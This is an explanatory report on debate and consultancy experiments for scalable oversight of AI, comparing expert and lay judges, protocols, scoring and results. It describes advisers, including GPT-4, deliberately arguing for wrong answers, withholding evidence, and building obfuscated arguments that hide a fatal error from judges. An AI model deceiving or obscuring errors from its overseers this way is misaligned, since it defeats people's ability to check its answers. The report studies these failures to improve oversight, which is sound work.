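# Expert and lay judges in AI debate and consultancy experiments

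## What the experiments measure and who counts as an expert

Debate and consultancy experiments test whether a person can find the correct answer to a question when their only help comes from advisers who know more but may be arguing for a wrong answer. In a *debate*, two advisers argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. In a *consultancy*, a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is correct half of the time. Both people and large language models, the text-generating AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT, have served as advisers and judges.

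These experiments are of interest because of a problem in AI safety. Developers shape a language model's behaviour largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and training pushes it towards the kind they rate highly. If the raters cannot tell a true answer from a false one, the model learns to sound right. Researchers use the term *scalable oversight* for supervision that would keep working on a system more able than its supervisors. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* that no system yet exceeded human abilities across the board, so nobody could study the problem directly. Researchers instead create the gap artificially by making the judge weaker than the adviser in some respect, then compare the judge's choice with an answer they already have.

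Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a remedy in *AI safety via debate*. In their example, someone asks where to go on holiday, and one AI system proposes Alaska while the other proposes Bali. Bali sounds warmer, but the first system objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The traveller has to judge only the final point in dispute, rather than everything that matters about Alaska and Bali. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and colleagues treated whether this is true in any particular setting as a question for experiment.

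### One question under two protocols

In this invented example, a judge who has not read a short story must decide why its lighthouse keeper puts out the lamp one night. Answer A is that he wants to save oil, and answer B is that he wants to keep a customs boat from landing. The answer key, meaning the answer the dataset records as correct, is B. The rules below come from *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023). Most of the advisers and judges in that study came from a university debate team.

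In the debate, the judge reads the question with its two answers and states a starting probability, here 50% for each. Both advisers can read the whole story. They write their opening statements at the same time, without seeing each other's. Each statement can have up to 750 characters, of which 250 may be quotation. The software highlights genuine quotations, so the judge can trust that those words appear in the story. The adviser for A quotes a line about the last eleven barrels of oil and no supply boat before spring. The adviser for B quotes a passage in which the keeper watches the customs boat turn back to sea and only then strikes a match. The judge moves to 75% for B, asks whether the keeper had ever run short of oil before, and accepts a small penalty for another round. The adviser for A argues that bad weather turned the boat back. The adviser for B finds a passage in which the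 keeper burned the lamp all through a worse winter on less oil. The judge moves to 90% for B and stops.

The judge's score is log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the final probability on the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. In this example, the score is about −0.20. If the correct answer had been A, the same judge would have scored about −3.37, while a judge who stays at 50% and stops immediately gets −1. With this kind of rule, judges score best on average by reporting their honest probability, and the penalty for continuing keeps the advisers from revealing the entire story piece by piece.

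The consultancy uses the same story and question but only one adviser. A coin toss decides which answer the adviser must defend, and the limits double to 1,500 characters and 500 characters of quotation, so that the judge sees as much text per round as before. Suppose the coin picks A. The adviser quotes the line about the barrels. When the judge asks whether anyone came near the island that night, the adviser says only that the keeper saw some lights far out, which is true. There is no second adviser to quote the line about the match, which the judge would have read in the opening statement if the coin had picked B. The judge does not know whether the coin assigned the correct answer, and an honest adviser who has no contrary evidence to show looks much the same as a dishonest one who is withholding it.

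Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of ordinary human feedback, in which a single adviser faces no opponent and deliberately tries to mislead the judge in half of the sessions. It is the baseline that debate should outperform. The details vary between experiments. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models as advisers, fixed the length at three rounds, and in some conditions gave the judge a finished transcript with no chance to ask questions.

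All of these set-ups differ from the 2018 proposal in two ways. Irving's debaters choose their own answers, which may be the same, whereas the experimenters assign opposing ones. Irving's debate is also a method for training AI systems, which would learn over many games what persuades a judge. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) state in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that their advisers were existing models following written instructions. The judge's accuracy in such a test is therefore a proxy for how well debate would work as a training signal.

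### How to read an accuracy figure

*Judge accuracy* is the share of questions on which the judge's choice matches the answer key. For a consultancy, Khan and colleagues compute it as a mean of two cases:

accuracy = ½ × (accuracy with a correct adviser + accuracy with an incorrect adviser)

A judge who is right 95% of the time when the adviser defends the truth and 60% of the time when the adviser defends the falsehood has an average accuracy of 77.5%. A judge who is right 77.5% of the time in both cases has the same average, but how far each judge can be relied on in a given case is very different. A judge who believes every adviser scores 100% in the first case and 0% in the second, which averages to 50%, the same as guessing. A judge who disbelieves every adviser also averages 50%.

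For this reason it helps to look separately at *wrong-side rejection*, the share of cases with a false argument in which the judge does not accept it. In the example it is 60%. When Michael and colleagues split their consultancies this way, human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time, so wrong-side rejection was again 60%. A debate with two possible answers always has exactly one false side, so wrong-side rejection equals judge accuracy. The two measures can differ if the judge may abstain or has more than two answers to choose from, because the judge can then reject a false argument without choosing the right answer.

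The coin toss is also the least realistic part of consultancy, because people consult an adviser they expect to be right more often than not. In *open consultancy* the adviser argues for the answer it would choose, so it is right as often as its ability allows. Fabien Roger introduced the term in 2024. His definition included training the adviser to convince its evaluator, but later experiments have mostly dropped the training. Kenton and colleagues took their existing consultancies and kept those in which the assigned answer matched the one the model gave when they asked it directly.

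On questions with a hidden text, Kenton's adviser model chose the correct answer 88% of the time. Weighting the invented judge's 95% and 60% by 88 and 12 instead of 50 and 50 raises its accuracy from 77.5% to 90.8%, with no improvement in the judge. A judge who always agreed with the adviser would score 88%. A high figure from an open consultancy therefore means little until it is compared with the score from deference alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) set up this comparison deliberately in *Confirmation bias*. They picked questions on which their model was right 75% of the time and told participants that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

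Open consultancy also provides few questions that test whether judges reject an adviser arguing for the wrong answer. With 128 questions per task and an adviser that errs on 12% of them, there are only about fifteen per task, and these are probably not typical. Kenton's judges did worse when the adviser had chosen the wrong answer itself than when it had been assigned that answer. The researchers suspect that questions that fool the adviser are harder than average for everyone.

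### Three meanings of "expert"

Most of these papers contrast experts with non-experts, but the contrast is rarely like the one between doctors and patients.

In the lighthouse example, the "experts" are *informed readers*, meaning people or models that can see the source text. Much of the research uses the word this way because it relies on QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about long texts, many of them short stories of around 5,000 words. Debate researchers favour its old science-fiction stories, which a judge can know nothing about beforehand, and keep the questions that careful readers get right and hurried ones tend to miss. In 91% of Michael's debates, the judge began close to undecided, with an opening probability between 45% and 55%.

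A *domain expert* is someone with advanced training in the subject of the question, and a *lay judge* is someone without it. Experiments that need expert-level questions usually take them from GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote the questions so that the answers would be hard to find by searching the web. Researchers still test language models on Diamond, the most strictly filtered subset of GPQA, as in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026).

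Another kind of expert is the *more capable model*, which reasons better than its judge or learned more in training, though it has no hidden text or degree.

Applying a result from one of these settings to another is risky because judges need different things to close the knowledge gap in each. In the lighthouse question, one highlighted sentence about a match closes most of the gap, and half an hour with the story would close the rest. Now suppose the question is which product a chemical reaction yields, and the adviser for the wrong answer accurately quotes a textbook rule that holds only in a different solvent. A lay judge can confirm that the quotation is genuine but still not know whether the rule applies. A chemist may notice the problem without an opponent to point it out. So a good result for lay judges with verified quotations from a story does not establish that they would cope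 with the chemistry question, and the chemist's advantage on that question does not carry over to the lighthouse.

Irving and colleagues' example of a capable model is AlphaZero, which plays the board game Go at a superhuman level. Weaker players can't tell whether one of its moves is good, even though they can see the whole board and there is no passage to quote. A novice can still judge if a second copy of the program answers the move and the two play to the end, because the novice then only has to count the score. Few disputes in chemistry end in a score that a novice can count. A generally capable model may also lack knowledge of the subject. When Khan's group tried GPT-4, then a leading model, as a debater on GPQA, they had the impression that it knew too little to argue persuasively for either side.

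The experiments give some sign that the distinction matters. Khan and colleagues found that debate helped model judges who lacked the text, but did not help a weaker model judging stronger debaters when all of them had the same information. Kenton and colleagues used GPQA both with an article explaining the answer, which only the advisers could read, and without any article. Across their tasks with a hidden text, debate generally beat leaving the judge to answer alone. On tasks without one, they saw a small advantage or none. These results come from language models of 2023 and 2024, and both groups suspected that the judges' weakness was part of the explanation. Still, a benefit that depends on a hidden text is weak evidence that debate helps when the judge's difficulty is understanding the subject.

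In these experiments, "expert" usually describes the adviser, but whether subject knowledge helps a person reject a false argument is a question about the judge. Some papers do report an "expert judge". In Khan's paper, this is a judge with access to the story. A model judge with that access scored 92.5%, which is a ceiling for reading comprehension and doesn't measure how well trained people judge arguments in their own field.

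### Sandwiching

In *sandwiching*, a design that Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021 and Bowman and colleagues worked out in detail, domain experts check what non-experts achieve with a model. The experimenter looks for a task on which the model's ability lies between the two groups, already more capable than typical people but less reliable than specialists. Bowman and colleagues use the example of medical advice, because a language model has absorbed far more medical research than any one clinician, but also a great deal of outdated and wrong material. A group of people with no medical training tries to get consistently sound advice from the model without asking a clinician or opening a medical book. Only once the group is satisfied do clinicians compare the result with what the model does under their own careful supervision. If the lay group has failed, it revises its method and tries again.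 The hope is to find a method dependable enough to use where no expert is available to check.

In practice, sandwiching experiments tend to leave out the experts. Bowman's group used multiple-choice questions and substituted the answer key for expert judgment, a simplification they acknowledged and Kenton and colleagues later adopted. This makes the experiment far cheaper, but because no specialists take part, it shows only how far lay people fall short of the answer key, not of a specialist who faces the same arguments.

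The trial had five participants for each of two tasks, exam questions from many school and professional subjects and QuALITY questions with a five-minute limit, and they could chat freely with a model. The researchers excluded one person from each group who scored far higher unaided than the others (84% against 57% on the exams, 89% against 49% on QuALITY). The design required participants who did worse than the model on their own, so "non-expert" in effect meant someone who scored low enough. With the model's help, the remaining participants beat the model alone by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36.

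That looks like lay people supervising a system that knows more than they do, but Recchia and colleagues reexamined the data and were less sure. On the exam questions, participants who talked with the model for more than one turn were less likely to answer correctly, which would be surprising if cross-examination had helped them. Some of the gain could instead come from participants giving their own answer when they knew it and accepting the model's answer when they didn't. A person and a model working this way can score higher together than either would alone because the person knows some things the model doesn't, even if the person never recognizes a bad argument.

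*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the same design to software that a model writes from a user's plain-language requests. It brings back the expert as an evaluator who takes no part in producing the software. The non-expert is a user who cannot fully specify what they want or reliably check the result, because they lack programming skill or are simply not paying enough attention.

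## What theory predicts about a judge's subject knowledge

In theory, a debate judge needs very little subject knowledge. Irving and colleagues reasoned that an adviser who defends a falsehood must keep defending it as the dispute narrows, until the two sides disagree about something small enough for the judge to check.

One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose an adviser claims that there are 169 primes below 1,000, when there are 168. The opponent asks how many of them are below 500. Whatever the adviser answers, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and the opponent points to that half. After about ten halvings only one number is left, and the adviser has to insist that, say, 91 is prime. The judge can refute this by dividing 91 by 7. A judge who could never have counted the primes can therefore catch the error by adding, subtracting and testing a single number.

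Irving and colleagues made the idea precise with complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources they take to solve. They replaced the judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. On its own, H can answer the class of questions called P. If one adviser may show it a piece of evidence x, it can also settle the questions in NP, whose answers are quick to check but may be hard to find. With an opponent who replies y, the first adviser wins only if some x survives every possible reply:

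∃x ∀y: H(q, x, y) = 1

Each further round adds another layer. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play settles every question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy, and it assumes advisers who have unlimited computing power and never overlook a flaw.

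"AI Safety via Debate" also reports a small experiment in which the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. When the pixels were random, the judge named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. Accuracy rose to 88.9% when two programs took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false digit it had to name in advance. It was 74.4% when the second program could change its answer during the game. Neither program could misreport a pixel's value, so the judge always had some reliable evidence, as judges do when software verifies quotations from a story.

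### What the judge has to be able to do

People are less dependable than H, and Irving and colleagues listed several ways in which a human judge might fail. One is that the last point in a dispute may be small but still contain words the judge doesn't know. They imagine two advisers arguing over a proof thousands of pages long, in a field of mathematics the judge has never studied. If both advisers accept that the "free functor" is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique and that left adjoints are unique, the judge can conclude that the free functor is unique without knowing what a functor is. They expected this to leave readers uneasy, because a statement can look logical but contain a flaw, such as the textbook rule for the wrong solvent.

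Judges may also show belief bias, accepting an argument because they already believe its conclusion. A debate follows a single line of argument, which may rest on a premise that both advisers accept and the judge does not. It is also unclear how well a single line can represent the case for a conclusion that depends on weighing many pieces of evidence. Leike and colleagues (2018) asked in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* whether debate's central assumption holds for statements that are not easy to fact-check.

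Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, argued that only experiments on people could answer such questions. They described debate as an amplifier. A judge who is biased but willing to change their mind could reach better conclusions with debate than alone, while a judge who welcomes whatever confirms a prejudice would reward advisers for supplying it. If so, debate would work only for judges above some threshold of ability, though Irving and Askell call the threshold an intuition and say it might vary widely between questions.

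They distinguished this ability from knowledge. Expertise often fails to carry over between fields, and they thought that skill in evaluating arguments might carry over better. They cite some research finding that domain expertise reduces bias, but also evidence that expert political forecasters may do worse than non-experts. So the theory gives no firm reason to expect a chemist to judge a chemistry debate better than a careful lay person.

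Irving and Askell proposed testing lay judges with human experts as advisers, and tried it informally with questions from theoretical computer science. In the first debate, even the lay person who had been present throughout chose the liar, because they misunderstood the question. The honest adviser did not know what the judge was thinking and never corrected the mistake. In the next debate, the researchers let the judge ask questions.

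### The physics debates

A team at OpenAI pursued this design in the second half of 2019. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates about short, tricky problems from the book *Thinking Physics*. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the question is whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when the ice melts. (It stays the same, because a floating object displaces its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing.) The advisers, some of them hired contractors, counted as experts because they understood the chosen problems deeply and were confident of the answers. One honestly defended the correct answer and the other defended a worse one. The team wanted the judges, who were not experts, to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate.

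Free-form debates did not work reliably, even with very capable and motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest advisers avoided questions, pretended to misunderstand them and steered attention away from the weak parts of their case. The researchers then required advisers to break each argument into short claims and to focus each new round on one disputed claim.

A dishonest adviser could exploit ambiguous words. In a problem about a floating iceberg, one argued that when the trapped air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means the ice and the air together, its displacement does not increase. If it means the ice alone, the displacement increases but no water spills. The adviser could switch between these meanings depending on which step the opponent attacked, and the trick was hard to explain to a lay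 judge in 250 characters. To counter it, the team introduced cross-examination, in which an adviser questions a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate, who does not know how the argument has developed since. With human advisers, a teammate could play the copy.

*Debate update*, a later account of the same line of work by Barnes and Christiano, explains how the researchers chose judges. Workers recruited online had often been inattentive or reasoned poorly, so the researchers accepted only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. This selected judges who reasoned well but knew little physics, which suits a test of lay judges. Physicists would normally have been excluded, so these debates don't compare lay judges with domain experts. They also provide no estimate of accuracy, because the team had given up statistical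 comparisons so they could find and fix failures quickly.

### Obfuscated arguments

After these repairs, Barnes and Christiano still could not fix one failure. A dishonest adviser could build a long argument with a fatal error that nobody, including the adviser, could locate. They call this an *obfuscated argument*.

Formal logic provides an example of the method. An adviser has to defend a false statement F, so they pick a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false and claim both "A" and "if A, then F". Because F is false, exactly one of these claims is false, but nobody can tell which without knowing whether A is true. The adviser then splits each claim in the same way, using new uncertain statements. After ten rounds, there are 1,024 small claims and only one is false. If the judge checks one at random, it will be true more than 99.9% of the time.

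The honest opponent of an obfuscated argument knows that the conclusion is wrong but can say only that there must be an error somewhere. This doesn't help the judge much, because a dishonest opponent can say the same about a sound argument. Barnes and Christiano thought they could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying. Sound arguments for the same questions were also long. Two that they had written out less than halfway had about 30 steps each. The advisers disagreed most about a final step when one was roughly 100% confident in it and the other 96%. To side with the honest adviser, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to ask.

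According to one explanation, experts can be justifiably 90% confident in far more answers than they could defend, in a reasonable time, with an argument that a lay person can verify at every step. An expert's concepts make the argument much shorter, and the expert may trust those concepts because of long experience with similar problems. Debaters can't rely on those concepts in front of a lay judge.

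A judge who shared those concepts could probably follow a shorter argument. They might still not find the hidden error, since the advisers understood the physics and couldn't find it either. But an expert judge may not need to find it, because both advisers knew that the conclusion was false, and a judge who knew as much physics could reject it on the same grounds. This doesn't work for questions that the judge couldn't have answered alone, which are the questions debate is meant for. When a reader asked whether the team had shown the transcripts to other experts, the reply was "Not systematically".

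### Prover-estimator debate

One response to obfuscation is to have advisers write out their entire case. The protocol in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) lets an honest adviser win with limited computation, provided the whole argument is written out in steps a person could judge. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that such an argument can be far too long to produce, even when the AI system itself reached the answer in a few steps.

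In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) instead changed what each adviser has to do. A *prover* breaks the answer into subclaims. An *estimator* gives each subclaim a probability of being true, but does not have to find a false one. The prover then chooses one subclaim, says whether its probability is too high or too low, and breaks it down further. This continues until the remaining claim is simple enough for a person to judge. The prover's reward is larger the further the estimate was from the truth, but only if the prover named the direction of the error correctly.

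Suppose a false answer rests on ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither adviser knows which. In the original form of debate, the opponent has to pick out the false subclaim and will usually fail. In prover-estimator debate, the estimator can say that each subclaim has a 90% chance of being true and that exactly one is false. The prover can do no better than choose at random, and will usually land on a true subclaim whose estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If the prover hides the error again at the next level, the gap shrinks to about one point, and the reward becomes too small to make obfuscation worthwhile.

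An estimator could use the same trick against a true answer, spreading a little doubt over many sound subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore promise the honest prover a win only if the argument is *stable*. An argument has stability ρ if changing each subclaim with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε. In their example, two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. Overturning the majority means reversing a quarter of those favourable studies, so ε is ¼, the conclusion is certain to change, and ρ is 4. By the same definition, an argument that fails if any one of its ten subclaims fails has a ρ of 10. (The first version of the paper defined stability differently, which led to an error in the main theorem. The July 2026 revision corrects it.)

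Prover-estimator debate saves work compared with writing out the full argument only when ρ is much smaller than the number of subclaims. It also rejects a true answer that has no stable argument. This is a serious restriction for the physics debates, because Barnes and Christiano found that even honest arguments there could be long chains in which one error might undermine the whole argument. The method probably would not have fixed those debates.

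The guarantee for true answers also requires a prover that can correctly answer every subclaim it relies on. The estimator needs somewhat more computing power than the prover to defeat false answers. The theory makes an even stronger assumption about the judge: it models human judgement as an *oracle*, which answers any question in a single step, and defines the correct answer in terms of what the oracle would say. If lay judges share a misconception about floating ice, the misconception counts as true under the theorem. The theorem therefore doesn't establish whether the last question should go to a lay judge or a domain expert.

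### Knowing the answer or deferring to the adviser

A judge with subject knowledge may already know the answer, or may understand the argument well enough to see what is wrong with it. An accuracy figure combines these two effects. The following model, which is original to this report, shows what a judge can achieve without evaluating any arguments.

Take a question with two possible answers and a single adviser. The judge knows the correct answer with probability k, and then chooses it whatever the adviser says. Otherwise the judge follows the adviser with probability d and picks the other answer with probability 1 − d. This gives:

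accuracy with a correct adviser = k + (1 − k)d

accuracy with an incorrect adviser = k + (1 − k)(1 − d)

The second line is the rate of wrong-side rejection. In a 50/50 consultancy, overall accuracy is the mean of the two lines, k + (1 − k)/2, because the deference rate d cancels out. The table shows a judge who knows 20% of the answers, both in a 50/50 consultancy and with an adviser who is right 75% of the time.

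| Deference when the judge doesn't know (d) | Accuracy with a correct adviser | Wrong-side rejection | Accuracy, adviser right 50% of the time | Accuracy, adviser right 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| 75% | 80% | 40% | 60% | 70% |
| 50% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 0% | 20% | 100% | 60% | 40% |

A judge can thus reject between a fifth and all of the false arguments and still be 60% accurate. The same judge would score 60% with no adviser by guessing whenever they did not know the answer. A 50/50 consultancy experiment therefore shows that arguments helped only if judges did better than they would have done alone. When the questions are about a story the judge cannot read, k is close to zero, so any accuracy reliably above 50% must come from the exchange. But k is unknown for chemistry questions unless the experimenters measure it.

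A domain expert who knows 60% of the answers and, like this lay judge, always defers on the rest would be 80% accurate in the 50/50 consultancy, compared with 60% for the lay judge. The expert would also reject 60% of false arguments, compared with the lay judge's 20%. The expert would therefore appear much better at resisting false arguments, even though neither judge assesses any of them.

With an adviser who is correct 75% of the time, the lay judge who always defers scores

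0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.80

This is five percentage points above the adviser alone, again without any evaluation of arguments. Recchia and colleagues suspected this strategy in the data from Bowman's trial.

The 80% figure depends on the assumption that the judge's knowledge is independent of the adviser's errors. Out of 100 questions, the judge knows 20, and the adviser would be wrong on five of those. If the judge knows only answers that the adviser also gets right, the pair scores 75%, the same as the adviser alone. If the adviser is wrong on all 20, the pair scores 95%. When the judge and adviser find the same questions hard, the result should be closer to 75%. The model also leaves out judges who are confident but mistaken, as experts can be.

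In a debate, the two advisers disagree, so a judge cannot defer to both. If this judge ignores the arguments and guesses when they don't know the answer, accuracy is 60% again. But a second adviser does not guarantee that the judge will check anything. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had language models judge answers to programming and logic problems, with and without a critic. The critic improved the judgments in three of five pairings of models. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked less for itself after reading the critique.

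## Reading-comprehension experiments with lay judges

After the physics debates, researchers who wanted accuracy figures turned to questions about short stories. Four experiments published between 2022 and 2024 used people as judges. In the first two, the judges could look at the story briefly, and reading arguments for both answers did not make them more accurate. In the other two, the judges could not see the story, and they were more accurate with two opposing advisers than with one.

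### Which questions count as hard

All four experiments took their questions from *QuALITY* (2021). Pang, Parrish and colleagues hired 22 writers, most with degrees or work experience in literature or teaching, who read each text in full and wrote ten questions about it with four options each. Five people then tried each question under a time limit. They read the question first, then had 40 seconds to skim the text or search it for keywords, and five more seconds to choose an answer. Three to five others read the whole text at their own pace, answered the question, and said whether one option was clearly the best and which wrong option was most tempting.

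The answer key is the majority choice of the untimed readers and the question writer, and it differs from the writer's own answer on about 4% of questions. The team dropped questions that had no majority answer or that most readers found ambiguous, which left 6,737. A question is "hard" if most of the 45-second readers got it wrong, and 3,360 questions qualified. Hard questions take time rather than training, since the people who answered them correctly were workers recruited online who had read the text.

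Pang and colleagues had three new people answer each of 367 questions to see how often careful readers agree with the answer key. Their majority vote matched the key on 93.5% of all the questions and 89.1% of the hard ones. The 89% figure has become the usual benchmark for an informed reader, although it doesn't quite match the conditions of the experiments that use it. A majority vote of three is usually more accurate than one person's answer, but these readers also had to choose from four options, while a debate judge has only two.

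The two later experiments also kept only hard questions that every untimed reader had answered correctly, which makes the answer key look more reliable than it would on an unfiltered set. Khan and colleagues therefore treated 89% as the minimum accuracy they would expect from an informed reader on their questions. Michael and colleagues asked their advisers, who had read the stories, to rate how correct each official answer was, and estimated from the ratings that a perfect judge would agree with the key about 92.5% of the time.

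### Judges who could look at the story

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested debates with one argument for each side and no replies. Fourteen freelance writers read the stories and wrote arguments of up to 500 characters, each supported by one to three short quotations. Writers earned 10 cents for each judge who accepted an argument for a correct answer and 50 cents for each who accepted one for a wrong answer, because wrong answers were harder to defend.

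The judges were 194 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, who had passed a short reading test. They could see the full story and had 90 seconds to choose between two answers. In one condition they had only the story. In another they also saw quotations for each answer, which they could click to find in the text. In the full condition they saw both the quotations and the arguments.

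Judges who saw only the story answered 63–70% of questions correctly, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong option. Adding quotations raised accuracy to 72–74%, but adding arguments to the quotations did not improve it further (68–72%). Judges were slightly more likely to choose an answer if its argument was longer, by about 1.2 percentage points for every ten extra words, even though true and false arguments did not differ reliably in length.

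In a follow-up survey of 91 judges, 51 said they had used the arguments. Another 21 had ignored them, some from the start and others after finding them too misleading, but neither approach was associated with higher accuracy. Workers who did well with only the story also tended to do well with arguments. Parrish and colleagues thought this was because some people were better at guessing which words to search for. They doubted that the short time limit explained the result, since accuracy in a pilot had barely changed between 60 and 120 seconds. They thought a more likely problem was that the writers had worked independently, so nobody pointed out what the other side had left out.

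*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested that explanation by adding rebuttals. One question asks for the main concern of an alien ship that is carrying off some humans. The correct answer is that it wants to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer replaces the masters with bounty hunters. The side defending the wrong answer quotes the ship's references to its "masters" and infers that these are probably bounty hunters, who would want their captives intact. In the rebuttal, the other side objects that the story never mentions bounty hunters, and quotes a line in which the ship explains that its masters only want to examine the humans.

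For this experiment, the researchers chose 32 people from 144 applicants based on their writing and experience, preferring teachers, writers and lawyers to programmers and doctors. They then kept the 16 who did best in a pilot, so the judges were far from a random sample of the public. Each judge had up to five minutes per judgement, again with access to the story, and answered on a seven-point slider whose middle position meant abstaining.

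The researchers tried two payment schemes. Under the first, judges earned the most by abstaining when they were less than about 60% sure. The second raised this threshold to 75%, after some judges said they disliked looking indecisive or thought they were supposed to pick a side. The table gives the final judgements, which judges in the argument conditions made after reading the rebuttals.

| What judges saw besides the story | Abstaining pays below | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
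|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations | 60% sure | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Quotations, arguments and rebuttals | 60% sure | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| Quotations | 75% sure | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Quotations, arguments and rebuttals | 75% sure | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

When abstentions are excluded, judges who saw only quotations were right 81% of the time under the first payment scheme and 83% under the second. With arguments and rebuttals, the figures were 78% and 83%. Parrish and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of the arguments, the rebuttals or the payment scheme on this measure. With 16 judges, the study could easily have missed a difference of a few points in either direction, but a large benefit is unlikely.

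The payment scheme reduced how often judges accepted a false argument from 20.7% to 13.3%, so wrong-side rejection rose from 79% to 87%. Much of this improvement came from judges being more cautious, since the share of correct answers also fell, from 72% to 65%. If an experiment reports only wrong-side rejection, readers could mistake this caution for better judgement.

Poor writing was probably not the reason for the null result. When the researchers rated a sample of the arguments and rebuttals out of ten, every category averaged above seven, and the great majority of rebuttals addressed the argument they were meant to answer. On some of the sampled questions, one answer was plainly false, and its defender had to lie or take facts out of context. Others asked for an interpretation, such as the mood of the story, and both answers were somewhat defensible. The researchers suspected that these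 interpretive questions made reading comprehension an especially difficult task for debate.

### A hidden story with human advisers

Michael and colleagues did not let the judge read the story. Their 19 participants served as both advisers and judges: 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team, six members of the research team, and a master's student who had spent six years studying Jewish legal argument. They followed the rules of the lighthouse example, and no one judged more than one question about the same story. The researchers also ran sessions in which GPT-4 replaced the human advisers.

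| Advisers | Protocol | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Average judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| People | Consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 | Consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

Judges scored above −1, the score for staying at 50% and stopping immediately, only in debates between people. In the other three settings they scored below that, even though they picked the right answer about three-quarters of the time or more. The scoring rule penalizes confident mistakes most heavily, and judges were prone to them. Even in human debates, the judgements they made with at least 95% confidence were right only 88% of the time.

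The ten-point gap between human debate and human consultancy has a p-value of 0.04. If the two protocols were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 4% of the time. The percentages imply 24 wrong judgements in the debates and 25 in the consultancies. One more wrong judgement in the debates would have raised the p-value to about 0.06, above the usual 0.05 threshold. The calculation also treats every session as independent, but some sessions shared a story or even a question.

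The researchers did not run the conditions in parallel either. They began the debates in February 2023, added consultancy in June and GPT-4 in July, and the participants changed over those months. Judges may have been more practised by the time they judged consultancies, which would make consultancy look better than it is. But the consultants had also had more time to learn how to defend a wrong answer, which would make it look worse. Michael and colleagues checked their result with partial controls, which cannot fully separate the effect of the protocol from that of timing.

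#### Honest and dishonest consultants

Since dishonest human consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time, the 74% average implies that judges were right close to 90% of the time when the consultant was honest. With GPT-4 the pattern was reversed, and judges were right in 74% of the sessions in which it argued for the correct answer and 87% of those in which it argued for the wrong one. The researchers attribute this to GPT-4 lying badly. In their account, a judge who caught it in a lie knew it was arguing for the wrong answer, but a judge who caught no lie could not be quite sure it was arguing for the right one.

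GPT-4 was also poor at using evidence. About a quarter of the text it quoted in consultancies, and a third in debates, had already appeared in the same session, compared with 2–3% for human advisers. The 80% accuracy of its consultancies is therefore better evidence that a 2023 model was limited as a deceiver than that relying on a single adviser is safe. A model that could hide evidence as well as the student debaters would probably have lowered that accuracy.

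#### Differences between judges

Some judges were much more accurate than others. The best two were right in all 36 human debates they judged between them, and everyone in the top half was right at least 90% of the time, so the remaining judges must have averaged below 84%. Subject knowledge cannot explain this, because none had read the story they were judging. Some were presumably better at questioning advisers and weighing their answers, and with so few debates per judge, luck must have played a part too. A study comparing domain experts with lay judges would need enough of both to distinguish the effect of training from this variation between individuals.

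#### What went wrong

The researchers read the human debates and consultancies that had ended in a wrong judgement and recorded the causes, often more than one for each. In 52% of the failed consultancies, the judge never got the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. Failed debates had more varied causes. In 46% of them, the honest adviser had neglected important evidence, and in 38% the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest adviser. A third of the failed debates ended too soon, either after a single round or as soon as the judge changed their mind, which gave neither adviser a chance to respond. In 13%, the question was faulty.

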